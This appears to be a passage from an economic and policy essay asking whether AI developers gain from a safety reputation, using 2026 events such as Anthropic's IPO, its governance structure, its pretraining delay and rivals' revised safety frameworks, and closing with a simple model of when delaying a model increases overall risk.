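If Rolfes is right, D is lowest for a developer that already has customers. They will put up with a late model because switching is a nuisance, and a rival's lead may fade before they switch. A newcomer that waits three months has no existing customers to keep. The company that is already ahead would then give up the least to maintain a safety reputation, and we can't tell from the growth figures whether that reputation helped it get ahead.

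Part of the difficulty is that safety and quality overlap. Businesses want a coding agent that does what they ask and doesn't delete their files, and the training that produces this is partly alignment work. When customers pay for it, R is real, but it rewards safety work that also improves the product. We learn little from it about whether they would pay for work that only protects strangers, such as preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A better test would compare how banks and hospitals changed their spending after an incident with how software companies changed theirs, but I know of no public data that would allow it.

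### What staff will give up

Some researchers choose an employer for its safety record. Jason Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason and resigned within months. According to The State of AI, he said the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. A reputation that attracts such people also raises their expectations and makes their departures newsworthy.

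The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 9 October for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Nobody has yet shown that these disputes have made it harder for either company to hire.

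Research on other industries suggests that people accept lower pay for work they believe in. Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists took offers worth roughly a quarter less from companies that let them take part in open science. Krueger, Metzger and Wu used Swedish records in *The Sustainability Wage Gap* to show that workers earn about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, and that the gap is wider for skilled workers.

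As an invented example, a developer with 5,000 staff costing $1 million each a year would save $450 million a year from a 9% wage discount, worth $4.5 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, that would offset the loss from less than four days of delay on Gan's figures, or about six weeks if those figures are ten times too high. The larger benefit is probably that good researchers build better models. That would raise revenue rather than cut the wage bill, and again nobody could separate it from the effect of model quality.

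Staff can also press for caution collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The rule they were asking for would also bind their employers' rivals.

### What investors paid and who is in control

CBS News reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above the offer price of $83, and closed just over $97.

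Reports of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading range from $1.3 trillion to more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives the higher figure, based on the opening price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) give the lower. The fall in price during the day explains only part of the gap. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 13.4 billion shares for the lower figure and 17.9 billion for the higher, so the higher figure probably includes shares that staff and investors have a right to receive later. The $1.3 trillion figure is better for comparison with other listed companies.

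Investors don't seem to have paid extra for the safety brand. At that price Anthropic was worth about 20 times its annualised revenue in July. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its July revenue rate of $40 billion a year. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI's figure is a target, its revenue has grown since July, and it has a far larger consumer business. Anthropic also sold its shares in a bad month for the industry, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal. Still, I would have expected to see some sign of a large premium for caution.

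Investors knew about the caution because Anthropic had disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus, yet the shares still closed well above the offer price. Either investors thought a month or two mattered little, or they expected the company to make up the time.

Shareholders can do little about it in any case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose. Two special classes of share keep control away from ordinary investors:

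- The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, through a single Class F share.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

Neither class gives its holder a share of the profits, though the founders also own ordinary shares. This arrangement protects managers who rush a model as well as those who delay one at shareholders' expense. Because shareholders can't remove these managers, a falling share price can discipline them only by reducing the value of their own shares and the shares they use to pay staff.

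In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), an adviser on AI standards, asks who inside Anthropic could insist on a delay. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgement on whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their judgement only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses the same risks. Outside investors who sue to enforce the Trust's terms must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit, which very few could do at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

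Mowshowitz is also sceptical of the Trust, because he reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Sharma advises boards to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic could afford one. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the flotation at $131 billion, and the delay would cost about 4% of that ($5.4 billion, from the table above).

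### What developers did when safety cost them speed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. The third version of the policy replaced that commitment with published safety goals, and the company reports its own progress on them. According to the essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

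This is strong evidence that competitive pressure outweighs reputation. The company with the most to gain from a reputation for safety dropped its most demanding promise and cited competition as the reason. Its revenue then grew faster than ever. It seems that either few customers had read the policy or few minded the change.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

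If several developers adopt a clause that lets them lower their safeguards to just above those of their least careful rival, that rival can end up setting the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers rate their safeguards at 9, 8 and 3 out of 10, and each of the first two may drop to one point above the lowest. Both could fall to 4 without breaking a promise. The third developer might raise its own safeguards to avoid being responsible for that, but a company that rates its safeguards at 3 is unlikely to do so.

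Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability for safety rather than time. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. By early December, the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A developer can apparently do some safety work of this kind without falling behind its competitors. But the model still scores 81% on the hacking test, and anyone who downloads it can train it further.

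Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn was somewhat inconsistent. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A week later Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra, though it was still evaluating the model's safety. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

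On 30 November, Anthropic gave safety some priority over being first. Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei said the pretraining delay could grow if the safety work was not far enough along by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier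 model to address security*).

At Gan's rate, a six-week delay would cost a $1.3 trillion company about $49 billion. Amodei and his co-founders care about that much money, so they probably think the true cost is far lower. They have some reason to, because Anthropic kept selling its current models and its researchers could improve them by other means while pretraining was delayed. The delay shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it, at least when its founders can't lose their jobs over the decision. It doesn't show that customers or investors rewarded Anthropic for the delay.

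The share price cannot settle the matter either. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement added only a few weeks to the delay and some new commitments. A few days is also too short to judge whether rivals slowed in response.

Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, and let the government block a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its capabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation for its own benefit. The plan would suit a company that is ahead and has already paid for strict safeguards, but it would also remove most of D because it would bind every developer.

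### Whether a developer left behind can protect anyone

Kaplan makes a serious case for dropping the pause. He argues that if careful companies stop, careless ones will take their customers and decide how the most powerful models behave. A developer that falls behind also can't study the newest dangers in its own models, and governments have less reason to listen to it. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and describes halting development as "infeasible and undesirable".

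The argument depends on numbers that its supporters rarely give. Suppose that a careful developer has an 80% chance of being in front, and that its leading model would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. The less careful rival that leads the other 20% of the time carries a 2% risk. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1.2%. Now suppose that three months of extra testing would halve the careful developer's risk to 0.5% but make the rival more likely to lead:

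| Rival's risk | Overall risk without the delay | The delay backfires if the rival's chance of leading rises above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.2% | 47% |
| 4% | 1.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 24% |

If the rival is only somewhat worse, the delay makes the world safer unless it more than doubles the rival's chance of leading. If the rival is reckless, even a small loss of position outweighs the benefit of the delay. The defence therefore depends on evidence that rivals are much more dangerous, and every developer has an interest in believing that about the others. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each make the same argument about Anthropic.

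Kaplan's argument also fits poorly with what investors expect. They told Reuters that the lead would change hands among the main developers with each new generation of models, and Rolfes thinks a lead fades within a year. If so, a company that waits three months is unlikely to lose its influence for good. The exception would be a period in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, so that a small lead grows. Anthropic warned in an amended filing on 2 November that it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for such progress, and eight days later said it had done so, based on what it expects from future models. That makes Kaplan's argument stronger than it was in February, and it also raises the harm from any model that a developer releases too soon.
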